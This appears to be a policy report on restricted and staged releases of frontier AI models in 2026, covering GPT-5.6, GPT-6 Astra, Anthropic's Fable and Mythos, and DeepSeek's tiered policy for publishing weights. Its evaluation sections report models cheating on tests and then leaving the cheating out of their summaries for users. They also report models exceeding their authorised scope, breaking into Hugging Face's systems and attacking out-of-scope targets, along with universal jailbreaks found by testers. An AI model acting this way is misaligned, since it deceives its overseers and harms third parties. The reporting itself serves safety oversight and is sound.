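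Better classifiers are hard to build. In his October reply, Amodei explained that Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons also block many legitimate questions, because the company wants to catch almost all dangerous ones. Biologists joke about these safeguards, and competitors advertise that their own models are more permissive. In computer security, defenders and attackers often make the same requests, so a strict classifier could block the repairs that Glasswing was meant to encourage. The October programme partly avoids this problem by relaxing the blocks for people Anthropic has vetted.

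Critics doubted how much Anthropic was giving up. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that the company had listed its shares on 19 November and had already disclosed the pretraining delay to investors in October. Anthropic had also released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before the essay. The blog's main complaint is that outsiders cannot check the delay, because Anthropic set the original date and alone decides when it is satisfied. This argument is strongest against the pretraining delay, since customers can see whether a new model goes on sale. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei presented the company's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

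The pause also does not restrict other companies' models. Freedom Bunker counted four new Gemini 4 models from Google between mid-October and 18 November. Amodei wrote that leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, so a long pause by one of them would mainly affect its own position. He therefore wants a law that would let a government agency block the training or release of models above certain ability levels unless safety had improved to match. Diario TI notes that he did not suggest specific levels.

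Outsiders may still get some evidence about this pause. By the end of November, evaluators from METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture were working inside Anthropic under a promise the company had made in September. If they see enough and are allowed to publish what they find, they could show whether the classifiers had improved before releases resumed. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz writes that AI companies, worried about their intellectual property, had not given evaluators the full employee-like access they had promised.

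## GPT-5.6, 2026

OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 in June 2026 because the United States government asked it to, and it publicly objected to making this a regular practice. Anthropic, by contrast, restricted Mythos Preview voluntarily. GPT-5.6 has three versions, Sol, Terra and Luna, and Sol is the most capable. At first only about 20 companies could use them, and the public got access 13 days later. OpenAI kept the weights on its own servers throughout.

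| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs an executive order on government access to new models |
| 9 June | Anthropic launches Mythos 5 and Fable 5 |
| 12 June | The government bars foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic turns them off for everyone |
| 26 June | OpenAI opens GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies |
| 7 July | OpenAI announces a wider preview and a date for public release |
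| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public |

### The executive order

The White House's order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of hacking ability, decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", and design a voluntary procedure for developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would apply the threshold to each model. Under the voluntary procedure, a developer could ask whether its model qualified, give the government access to it, and choose the first outside users together with officials.

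Under the order, the government would have access for up to 30 days before a model's release to "other trusted partners". Press reports often describe this instead as 30 days before public release. A developer that followed the order would therefore give access first to the government, then to selected partners and finally to the public.

The order states that nothing in its testing provisions authorises mandatory licensing or approval of new models. Trump had planned to sign a broader version on 21 May but postponed the signing, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and technology executives (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

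Other parts of the order create a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches, and direct agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI security tools. These measures address the shortage of people to fix flaws once a model has found them, which Project Glasswing had exposed.

### The suspension of Fable 5

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, but Fable has safeguards for public use, some of which Anthropic lifts in Mythos. Ten days after the executive order, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using either. Anthropic turned both off for all users, including Americans. MacRumors (2026) reported that Anthropic had already taken part in a voluntary government review and added safeguards in response.

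Officials had been worried since April, when Anthropic warned about Mythos Preview. Sacks, who by June was co-leading Trump's council of science and technology advisers, said Anthropic's chief executive had alarmed Washington by describing "a cyber weapon called Mythos". Sacks thought there was some truth in the warning, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*.

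Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who now works for the AI security company Corridor, said almost nobody in his industry saw "any factual basis for this action". He had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research on Fable 5 and found no risks beyond those posed by other public models, including Chinese ones. He also said the order would hurt the United States in its competition with China.

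Stamos was arguing about marginal risk. If he was right, defenders lost a good tool and attackers lost nothing they could not get elsewhere. But the model under Fable's safeguards was probably better at hacking than most public models, so his conclusion depends on how well those safeguards held. The order's criterion, nationality, is harder to defend because it is a poor guide to intent. A ban on foreigners would keep out a Canadian hospital's security team but let in an American criminal.

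The government relaxed the restrictions for one group of users at a time. On 26 June it let some trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again, although the model has fewer safeguards, TechCentral reported. Fable 5 returned a few days before GPT-5.6's public release, according to Axios' *GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch imminent* (2026).

The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a national security risk after the company raised concerns about the use of AI in war, and Anthropic had sued. It was therefore reasonable to wonder whether the order was partly a punishment. The restriction of OpenAI two weeks later makes that less likely, although OpenAI received a request before launch, while Anthropic received a binding order after launch.

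### Who chose the customers

Two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 to a small group first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that officials made the request because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and they wanted to be sure of its safeguards.

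The evidence supports the comparison with Mythos. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reported that Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on a test of turning known flaws into attacks, while writing about a third as much text. UK AISI later found that Sol completed "The Last Ones", the institute's simulated attack on a company network, in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 6 for the newer version of Mythos Preview.

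OpenAI gave its own reason for a phased release, in addition to the government's request. It did not think Sol had reached Critical, the highest danger level in its safety rules, but said test thresholds could not capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools. This is close to Pineau's principle, because OpenAI was citing what it did not know.

Accounts of the government's role differ. OpenAI wrote that it had "shared" the participants' names with the government. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had to approve each customer and that OpenAI had not expected this. In July, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given the public launch a "green light". A White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and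 how widely to release their models.

The official was right about the text of the executive order. But OpenAI had just seen Anthropic lose its two best models despite cooperating, so refusing would have been risky. OpenAI's talks with the administration about GPT-5.6 began before that, which suggests fear was not its only motive. It also expected cooperation to be the quickest way to a broad release.

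OpenAI wrote that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users, developers, security teams and foreign partners. OpenAI sells access to those tools, so it had an obvious interest in saying this. Sam Altman objected more narrowly, saying that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he disliked "the government picking the customers".

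A government test can reveal how dangerous a model is, whereas a list of approved customers mainly determines who benefits first, and officials could use it to reward friendly companies. The best argument for involving the government in that choice is that officials may know which power companies or banks most need to repair their systems. OpenAI did not name its first customers, so outsiders could not judge whether the government had chosen them on that basis. An independent board, like the one Stanford researchers proposed for early access, could have chosen them with less suspicion of favouritism.

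### What testers learned in 13 days

OpenAI published a safety report, the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), when the preview began, and an updated one, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), at public release. The differences between them are the best public evidence of what happened during the preview.

The most important additions concern attempts to get past the safeguards. GPT-5.6 has several layers of safeguards, including training to refuse dangerous requests and separate programs that monitor what it writes and can stop an answer partway through. UK AISI tested them in several rounds and could see the monitoring program's reasoning, which a real attacker could not. In every round, it found "universal jailbreaks" for hacking, techniques that defeat the safeguards on many different requests. Developing one often took only hours, and the model seemed to stay just as capable. Some worked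 for long tasks, such as finding flaws and building attacks that exploit them.

OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the techniques that UK AISI reported, but UK AISI expected more testing to uncover similar ones. Four private testing firms also looked for universal jailbreaks, and OpenAI says it dealt with everything they found before launch.

Outside findings changed the safeguards before the public got the model, but it is much less clear that the preview was responsible. The private firms had access from 3 June, 23 days before the preview began, and OpenAI does not give dates for UK AISI's rounds. Neither group needed 20 companies to be using the model at the same time. The extra days helped only if some fixes would otherwise have come after the public launch.

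One large improvement certainly came earlier. OpenAI's automated search had found a jailbreak that let an attacker complete 10 per cent of a set of hacking tasks with the safeguards on, and further work reduced that to zero. Both reports include this result, so OpenAI had it by 26 June.

The July report also says that Sol's safeguards block about ten times more potentially harmful hacking activity than those of earlier models, though OpenAI's section on safeguards does not explain how it counted. OpenAI called this level of blocking a conservative starting point and let users retry blocked requests on a less capable model. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the monitoring system caught 81.6 per cent of high-risk hacking cases in the June report and 80.6 per cent in the July report. For biology, the figure was 94.8 per cent in both.

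There is no sign that OpenAI retrained the model during the preview. Both reports give the same scores for medical questions and for resisting instructions hidden in other text.

OpenAI had said the preview would test whether legitimate users could work normally despite the safeguards. The retry option may have come from their complaints, but OpenAI does not say so, and it does not appear to have published any findings from the 20 companies. On 7 July it said it was "expanding preview access globally", according to Nextgov's *OpenAI’s advanced GPT-5.6 models to be publicly released* (2026). The new users had the model only about two days before everyone else, which was too short to add much to what the preview could show.

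The government's findings are not public either. CAISI, the American testing institute, examined the model further during the preview, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI's July report describes hacking and safeguard tests by UK AISI and private companies, but not CAISI's. There may be good reasons to keep some results secret, since a description of a working jailbreak would help attackers. Disclosing whether CAISI had asked for changes would carry little such risk, and without that information outsiders can't tell whether the government's testing had any effect.

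The delay did little harm because it lasted only thirteen days and many customers could use GPT-5.5 in the meantime. But the benefit of waiting was also smaller, because OpenAI could have fixed the safeguards after launch.

### A fault that safeguards against misuse do not cover

According to both reports, GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what a user wanted, for example by taking actions nobody had requested, though it rarely did so. METR detected so much cheating by the model in its tests that it did not consider its estimate of the model's abilities reliable.

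The July report adds results from UK AISI, which found that the model tried to cheat in 12 per cent of samples from its hacking tests, slightly less than GPT-5.5. In one task that was impossible to complete, the model ran code on an outside service and set off a security alert at the institute. UK AISI also found that the model often left its cheating out of its summaries for users, even when it had called the behaviour cheating in its written reasoning.

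Vetting customers gives little protection against a model that exceeds its instructions, because a customer's good intentions do nothing to prevent it. A trustworthy bank can suffer as much as anyone else.

### What the testing framework leaves out

The executive order gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to set a threshold for deciding which models to restrict. GPT-5.6 was released publicly more than three weeks before that deadline, so officials had restricted it before they were required to have a threshold. OpenAI said officials supported a wider release unless the extra testing raised concerns, but neither side published what would count as a concern.

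The order's tests also measure only hacking ability, so a model could be very dangerous in biology and still fall below the threshold for a covered frontier model. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes the model as highly capable across all of SecureBio's biology tests, with OpenAI's filters for dangerous biology requests turned off. According to OpenAI's summary, SecureBio concluded that the model could substantially help some people, including laboratory experts with little computing experience.

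The order also does not distinguish hosted models from open-weight ones. Yet early government access would be most valuable for open-weight models, because nobody can recall them once they are released.

Chinese open-weight models are the largest gap in the framework, because it is voluntary and a Chinese company has little reason to give an unreleased model to the NSA. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June, four days after the government's order against Fable 5. CAISI published *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) on 8 July, 22 days after the model became available to download. The report found that GLM-5.2's hacking abilities were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February.

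Testing after release is still useful because it shows defenders what attackers can now do and provides the baseline for judging marginal risk. If the government stopped testing Chinese open-weight models, it could restrict American models for abilities that are already freely available, which was Stamos's complaint about the Fable order.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI restricted its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, differently. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the process. A model at the Critical level needs sufficient safeguards during development as well as before release.

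In hacking, a High model removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A Critical model could find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 High. It had found serious new flaws in widely used software, but it never produced a complete working attack in OpenAI's tests on well-defended programs such as web browsers.

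On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra might be Critical. OpenAI was also responding to a July incident in which agents it was running in a hacking evaluation broke into Hugging Face's systems. Limiting early access to a finished model could not have prevented that attack, because it happened during OpenAI's own testing.

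OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and said only a small group of testers would get Astra's full hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Two days later OpenAI began releasing the model to selected organisations, and paying ChatGPT users were to get it within days. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

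OpenAI at first kept all of GPT-5.6 from almost everyone. With Astra, it soon offered most of the model widely and restricted one dangerous ability, advanced hacking, to a few users. The public loses much less this way, since few people need help with advanced hacking. But this approach depends more on the safeguards, because any member of the public with access to Astra can try to jailbreak it, and UK AISI had defeated GPT-5.6's hacking safeguards in every round. OpenAI can still watch for such attempts and ban the user, but it has to notice them first.

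### GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been planned for October. Internal tests had shown that the model did not reliably stay within what users had authorised it to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

This looks like a clear case of a test result stopping a release. OpenAI had a finished plan and a strong commercial reason to follow it. GPT-6 Astra was already on sale, so competitors' access to similar abilities does not explain the decision. The evidence is second-hand, and OpenAI may have had other, undisclosed reasons.

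The fault was a more serious form of one that OpenAI had accepted in GPT-5.6. That model sometimes exceeded its instructions, but OpenAI considered this rare enough to release it. UK AISI's tests suggest that the problem had already grown in GPT-6 Astra. The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) that, with OpenAI's hacking safeguards off, a pre-release version carried out a simulated attack on targets outside its task in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI released Astra and held back its successor, so the limit it sets on this behaviour presumably lies somewhere between the two models, but it has not published a figure.

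In September, OpenAI called for industry-wide standards "with or without government support" and for compatible international rules on when development should slow or stop. A published limit on how often a model may exceed its authority would be a natural first step, because outside testers such as UK AISI already measure how often this happens.

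## DeepSeek's policy, 2026

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek, a Chinese company known for its open-weight models, published rules for withholding a model's weights. They are in a summary of its policy on large-scale ("systemic") risks from AI, which it posted in the transparency centre on its website. Under the policy, DeepSeek compares each new model with the best existing ones, and the better the new model does, the stricter the conditions for publishing its weights. The summary doesn't name any model whose weights DeepSeek would withhold under the rules. OpenAI, by contrast, had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra without having published a rule that required it to.

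### DeepSeek's earlier releases

DeepSeek released its best-known model, R1, in January 2025 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and modify it, including commercially. Companies could run R1 on their own machines, and cloud providers could sell access to it without involving DeepSeek, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia.

R1 had few built-in protections. Albergotti (2025) reported in *DeepSeek’s hidden security risks foreshadow AI’s future* that the security company Palo Alto Networks had found R1 particularly vulnerable to three jailbreaking techniques. Alex Stamos, who later criticised the American order against Fable 5, thought at the time that the danger from R1's weights was mostly theoretical. He expected it to grow once companies gave models more power to control computer systems.

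DeepSeek used the MIT licence again for later models, including V3.2 and V4 Pro, according to Alibaba Cloud's list of model licences, *开源模型协议条款说明*. When V3.2 came out in December 2025, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* pointed out that its system card mentioned no safety tests before release. DeepSeek might have run tests without publishing the results. Transformer doubted that V3.2 was capable enough to be dangerous, but argued that a developer has to find out whether a model is dangerous before publishing its weights.

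DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that the company's strongest future models would also be open, and that it used the same models internally that it released to the public (DonanımHaber's *Amerikalıları zora sokabilir*). He considered openness a good long-term strategy because a competitor with the weights would still need costly hardware and engineering skill to run them at scale. The December policy makes his promise conditional.

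### Why DeepSeek may have changed course

Evidence of misuse had grown by then. In October 2026, the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries (Ding and Anderson, *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*).

In September, a Chinese national standards committee warned that the most powerful models might get around their safeguards and resist being switched off. In October, the Ministry of Commerce proposed banning the export of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks. The draft could also restrict the export of "world-leading" language models. DeepSeek cannot keep published weights inside China, so if it expected such a rule, it would want a procedure for withholding its best models.

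DeepSeek could also gain commercially. Inc. Russia notes that if DeepSeek closed its best models, business customers would depend more on its servers, though they could switch to open models from Alibaba or Moonshot. DeepSeek says it remains committed to open weights because they help research, competition and security. All these motives could lead to the same policy, and nothing published yet shows which mattered most.

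### What each level requires

DeepSeek assesses a model in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control over AI. It sets a separate level for each area.

| Level | The model's ability in the area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | It passes the applicable safety assessment |
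| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | A red-line analysis, strict safeguards and approval by an internal ethics committee; DeepSeek also considers a staged release |
| L3 | Equal to or above the frontier | A red-line analysis, committee approval, and a written internal record showing a sufficient safety margin |

A red line is a level of risk that DeepSeek considers unacceptable. The safety margin is the distance between that line and the risk that remains after DeepSeek applies its safeguards, according to Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026). The frontier here means the best models that other companies offer through controlled channels, such as hosted access.

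At L2, DeepSeek has to consider a staged release but does not have to choose one, according to a summary by the Chinese technology site IT之家. At L3, the company keeps the weights private unless it can show the margin. If it can't, it may delay the release, substitute another version or limit some of the model's abilities, according to Inc. Russia.

Separate levels for each area prevent a low overall ranking from hiding one dangerous skill. They also help when comparing models. *Beyond the Binary*, a report from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, compares Anthropic's closed model Opus 4 with an updated R1, which anyone could download. Anthropic had flagged a potentially high risk that Opus 4 could help with weapons, including chemical and biological ones. R1 scored higher than Opus 4 on general tests in July 2025, but those scores could not show whether it was also more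 useful to someone making a weapon. Under the new policy, DeepSeek would have to test that ability.

### Separate approval for weights and hosted access

DeepSeek assesses each release channel separately, so approval to offer a model on its website or through its API does not cover publishing the weights. A model could be available on DeepSeek's servers for years without anyone being able to download it. Exame quotes the company as writing that the question is rarely whether to release a model, but through which channel and on what conditions.

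Once DeepSeek releases a model's weights, it controls only the version it hosts. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reports that the safeguards on its servers do not come with the weights. DeepSeek therefore tests every model it might open, to any degree, with the service's filters off.

Testing the model with its filters off is better than testing only the chatbot, but weaker than adversarial fine-tuning. The model still has any refusals it learned in training, and neither Liu nor Exame mentions a requirement to remove them before the test.

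DeepSeek also considers whether a model that can deceive people is inclined to do so, what resources it can use, and where people will run it. This makes sense for a hosted service. These factors give much less assurance about published weights, because anyone who downloads the weights can train a well-behaved model to behave badly and connect it to any tools they like. A committee that counts good behaviour towards the safety margin for published weights could easily overestimate that margin.

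### One model at all three levels

Suppose DeepSeek has finished a model and scored it out of 100 in each area. The model, scores and percentages below are invented.

| Area | New model | Strongest open-weight model | Frontier | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 62 | 55 | 80 | L2 |
| Chemical and biological harm | 41 | 48 | 70 | L1 |
| Manipulation | 66 | 60 | 65 | L3 |
| Loss of control | 30 | 38 | 52 | L1 |

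In the two L1 areas, the model only needs to pass the applicable assessment. For cyberattacks, DeepSeek must analyse how close the model comes to a red line, add safeguards and get the committee's approval. It might stage the release by first giving security companies hosted access for two months, then opening the service to the public, and finally publishing the weights.

The risk of manipulation is the obstacle to publishing the weights. Suppose the red line is a 4 per cent yearly chance that someone uses the model for a mass manipulation campaign, and DeepSeek estimates the chance at 3 per cent if it publishes the weights. If that estimate could be wrong by 2 percentage points, the true chance may be as high as 5 per cent, so the margin is too small. If the model runs only on DeepSeek's servers, with filters and monitoring, the estimate is 1 per cent and could be wrong by half a point.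 The company could then launch the hosted service without publishing the weights.

DeepSeek then retrains the model to be less persuasive. Its manipulation score falls to 58, which is L1, so the strictest remaining level is L2, for cyberattacks. The committee approves, and DeepSeek publishes the weights. But if outsiders can retrain the model to score 66 again, DeepSeek has released the ability it meant to hold back. A careful committee would ask for the score after hostile retraining.

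### How the baseline rises

Once the invented model's weights are public, the top cyberattack score among open-weight models rises from 55 to 62. If a rival developer followed DeepSeek's rules, its model scoring 61 would have needed a red-line analysis and committee approval the week before. Now that model would be L1 in that area and face much lighter requirements, although its hacking ability hasn't changed.

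L1 releases cannot raise the baseline by themselves, since each one is below the strongest open model. The baseline rises when a developer publishes a model at L2 or L3, or when a company with no such policy publishes something better. The line for L3 also moves as closed models improve, so an ability that once counted as frontier drops to L2, then to L1 when a stronger open model appears. Recent estimates mostly put open-weight models four to eight months behind closed ones, so the move from L3 to L1 could take less than a year.

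DeepSeek's levels therefore do not stop small increases from adding up. Suppose the strongest open model scores 55 for cyberattacks and each new open model scores 2 points higher than the last, while the frontier stays well ahead. After ten releases, the best open model scores 75, though none of the ten reached L3.

A fixed red line would limit the total. If the line were at a score of 70, the eighth release, at 71, would be the first to cross it. But according to the Bulgarian site Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, DeepSeek has written that its red lines rest mainly on expert judgement and on an international discussion that is only beginning. Experts may become less cautious as successive releases cause no obvious disaster. If they raised the line by one point after each release, the first model to cross it would be the fifteenth, at 85.

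The levels also leave a gap below the strongest open model, because an L1 model needs no red-line analysis. Suppose the red line is at 70 and another company publishes a model that scores 75. A DeepSeek model that scores 73 is over DeepSeek's own red line but counts as L1. The ordinary safety assessment might still catch it. Withholding such a model would often prevent little harm, since attackers already have a stronger one, but the rule lets the most careless developer set the level of danger that everyone else may match.

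The American think tank CNAS (2026) argues for judging an AI system's risk by what it can do, not only by how far it trails another. CNAS is writing about the threat that Chinese AI poses to the United States, but the argument applies to any developer. DeepSeek could follow it by running a red-line analysis on every model it opens, including those at L1. This would require more testing, though the company already has to test each candidate in all four areas to assign the levels.

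### "Below" and "no material added risk"

Thinking Machines used a different rule for Inkling. It published the model's weights after concluding that they were unlikely to add material risk beyond what open models already allowed. Each rule would permit some releases that the other would not.

A model can score below the strongest open one and still add material risk. If the strongest open model scores 55 for cyberattacks but needs eight expensive processors, a model that scores 54 and runs on a laptop gives many more people nearly the same ability. DeepSeek would class the laptop model as L1. Under the rule for Inkling, a developer would have to consider how many more people could now use the ability.

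A model can also score slightly above the strongest open model and add almost nothing to what is already available. The difference between 56 and 55, for example, is probably within the test's margin of error. DeepSeek would still have to treat the model as L2, which requires a red-line analysis and the committee's approval, while Thinking Machines could reasonably publish it.

"Below" is easier to apply, because people who agree on the tests will usually agree on the answer, and repeated use can't raise the maximum. "Material" requires judgement each time, and a developer could honestly judge each of the ten 2-point steps immaterial. But a developer limited to "below" could never publish an advance, which is the objection AI Frontiers raised to tying open models to existing ones. DeepSeek avoids this by leaving a way to publish at L2 and L3, so its policy depends on how strictly the committee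 handles those two levels.

### Previews before weights at other companies

Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows that a short preview may achieve little. Moonshot offered hosted access to the model for eleven days before releasing the weights. In a test by UK AISI, K3 broke out of its testing environment. It did not try to break into other companies' websites, but Ding and Anderson report that researchers thought the test showed a lack of cybersecurity controls. Moonshot reduced the offensive hacking abilities of a later model, K3.1 Pro, but this does not affect the copies of K3 that people have already downloaded.

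The French company Mistral likewise offered Mistral Large 4 first as a hosted preview, with the weights to follow. Such a preview is a safeguard only if a bad result could stop the release of the weights, and a company will find that harder to accept once customers expect them. DeepSeek's L2 is better in this respect because the company considers staging as part of deciding whether to publish.

Other Chinese developers had limited their releases before DeepSeek announced its policy. Alibaba released the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without publishing its weights. Tencent removed some hacking abilities from its Hy4 model before release. Xiaojian Li, the founder of the AI safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that keeping offensive hacking material out of training was "a good balance between cost and effectiveness" but not perfect. The safeguard would be similarly imperfect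 if DeepSeek published a weakened version of an L3 model.

These decisions suggest that practice in China was changing quickly, from a low starting point. Only 3.6 per cent (about 31) of the 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released in recent years came with published safety test results, according to an October 2026 analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, cited by Actualno.

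### Tiered release and scheduled release

*Beyond the Binary* proposes a tiered system in which openness is "in proportion to demonstrated safety". DeepSeek's policy is similar but requires different evidence. DeepSeek can open an L1 model largely because a stronger one is already public, whereas the Centre for Future Generations would want credible evidence that the model's own risks can be managed, whatever others have released. DeepSeek comes close to requiring such evidence only at L3.

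The Centre also wants common standards. It complains that one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to open, and that outsiders cannot check whether companies follow their own frameworks. Formal international certificates would take too long, so it suggests government AI institutes start by setting risk thresholds and documenting how to test for them. It recommends the British institute's "safety case", in which a developer makes precise claims about a model's safety and supports each with evidence and argument. DeepSeek's written record of the safety margin could serve as a safety case if outsiders could examine it.

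The Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, proposes releasing weights on a schedule after an independent evaluation, unless the evaluation gives a reason to withhold them. Tiered release has the opposite default, keeping weights private until the evidence supports opening them.

A schedule would make it harder for a company to cite safety indefinitely while protecting its sales. It would also give defenders a date to work towards, which Anthropic's Project Glasswing lacked. But a fixed date could leave evaluators short of time, as METR was with o3. Starting the schedule when the evaluation ends, instead of when the developer finishes the model, could avoid this.

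Either proposal would add an outside judge, which DeepSeek's policy lacks. It is not obvious who would judge a Chinese model, since the company may be unwilling to give an American institute early access.

### DeepSeek as its own judge

DeepSeek's ethics committee must have at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, and may invite outside experts when it considers this necessary. Its members come from the company's management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026). Some members will therefore vote on whether to release a product that their own teams built or will have to run. Liu doubts whether AI companies will keep self-imposed safety promises when these conflict with their commercial interests.

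The company also makes the comparisons that determine the level. It can measure open-weight models thoroughly because it can download and retrain them. The frontier is much harder to measure. A hosted model may refuse dangerous questions that it could answer, so DeepSeek will underestimate the frontier if it relies on ordinary access. A closed model that could score 80 might score only 40 if it refuses half the questions. This is the more cautious error, since DeepSeek's own model would then reach L3 sooner. But DeepSeek may also class an L3 model as L2 if it compares another company's best published score with a hurried test of its own model.

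DeepSeek cannot access Mythos Preview or Astra's full hacking abilities at all, because only selected users have them. For cyberattacks, where the case for caution may be strongest, it would therefore have to estimate the frontier from what its competitors choose to publish.

At L3, the evidence of a sufficient margin goes into an internal record. A written record is better than an unrecorded opinion because a regulator could ask for it and the committee would find it harder to change its reasons later. But other researchers cannot check it for mistakes, whereas OpenAI at least published its worst-case study of gpt-oss.

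As of early December 2026, DeepSeek had not announced a release under the policy. The day before publishing it, the company made public the code it uses to run V4.1 Flash on Huawei's Ascend chips, but this was software for an existing model (TechNode, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026). The policy applies to future releases, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), and DeepSeek has not said whether it would have classed any earlier model as L2 or L3.
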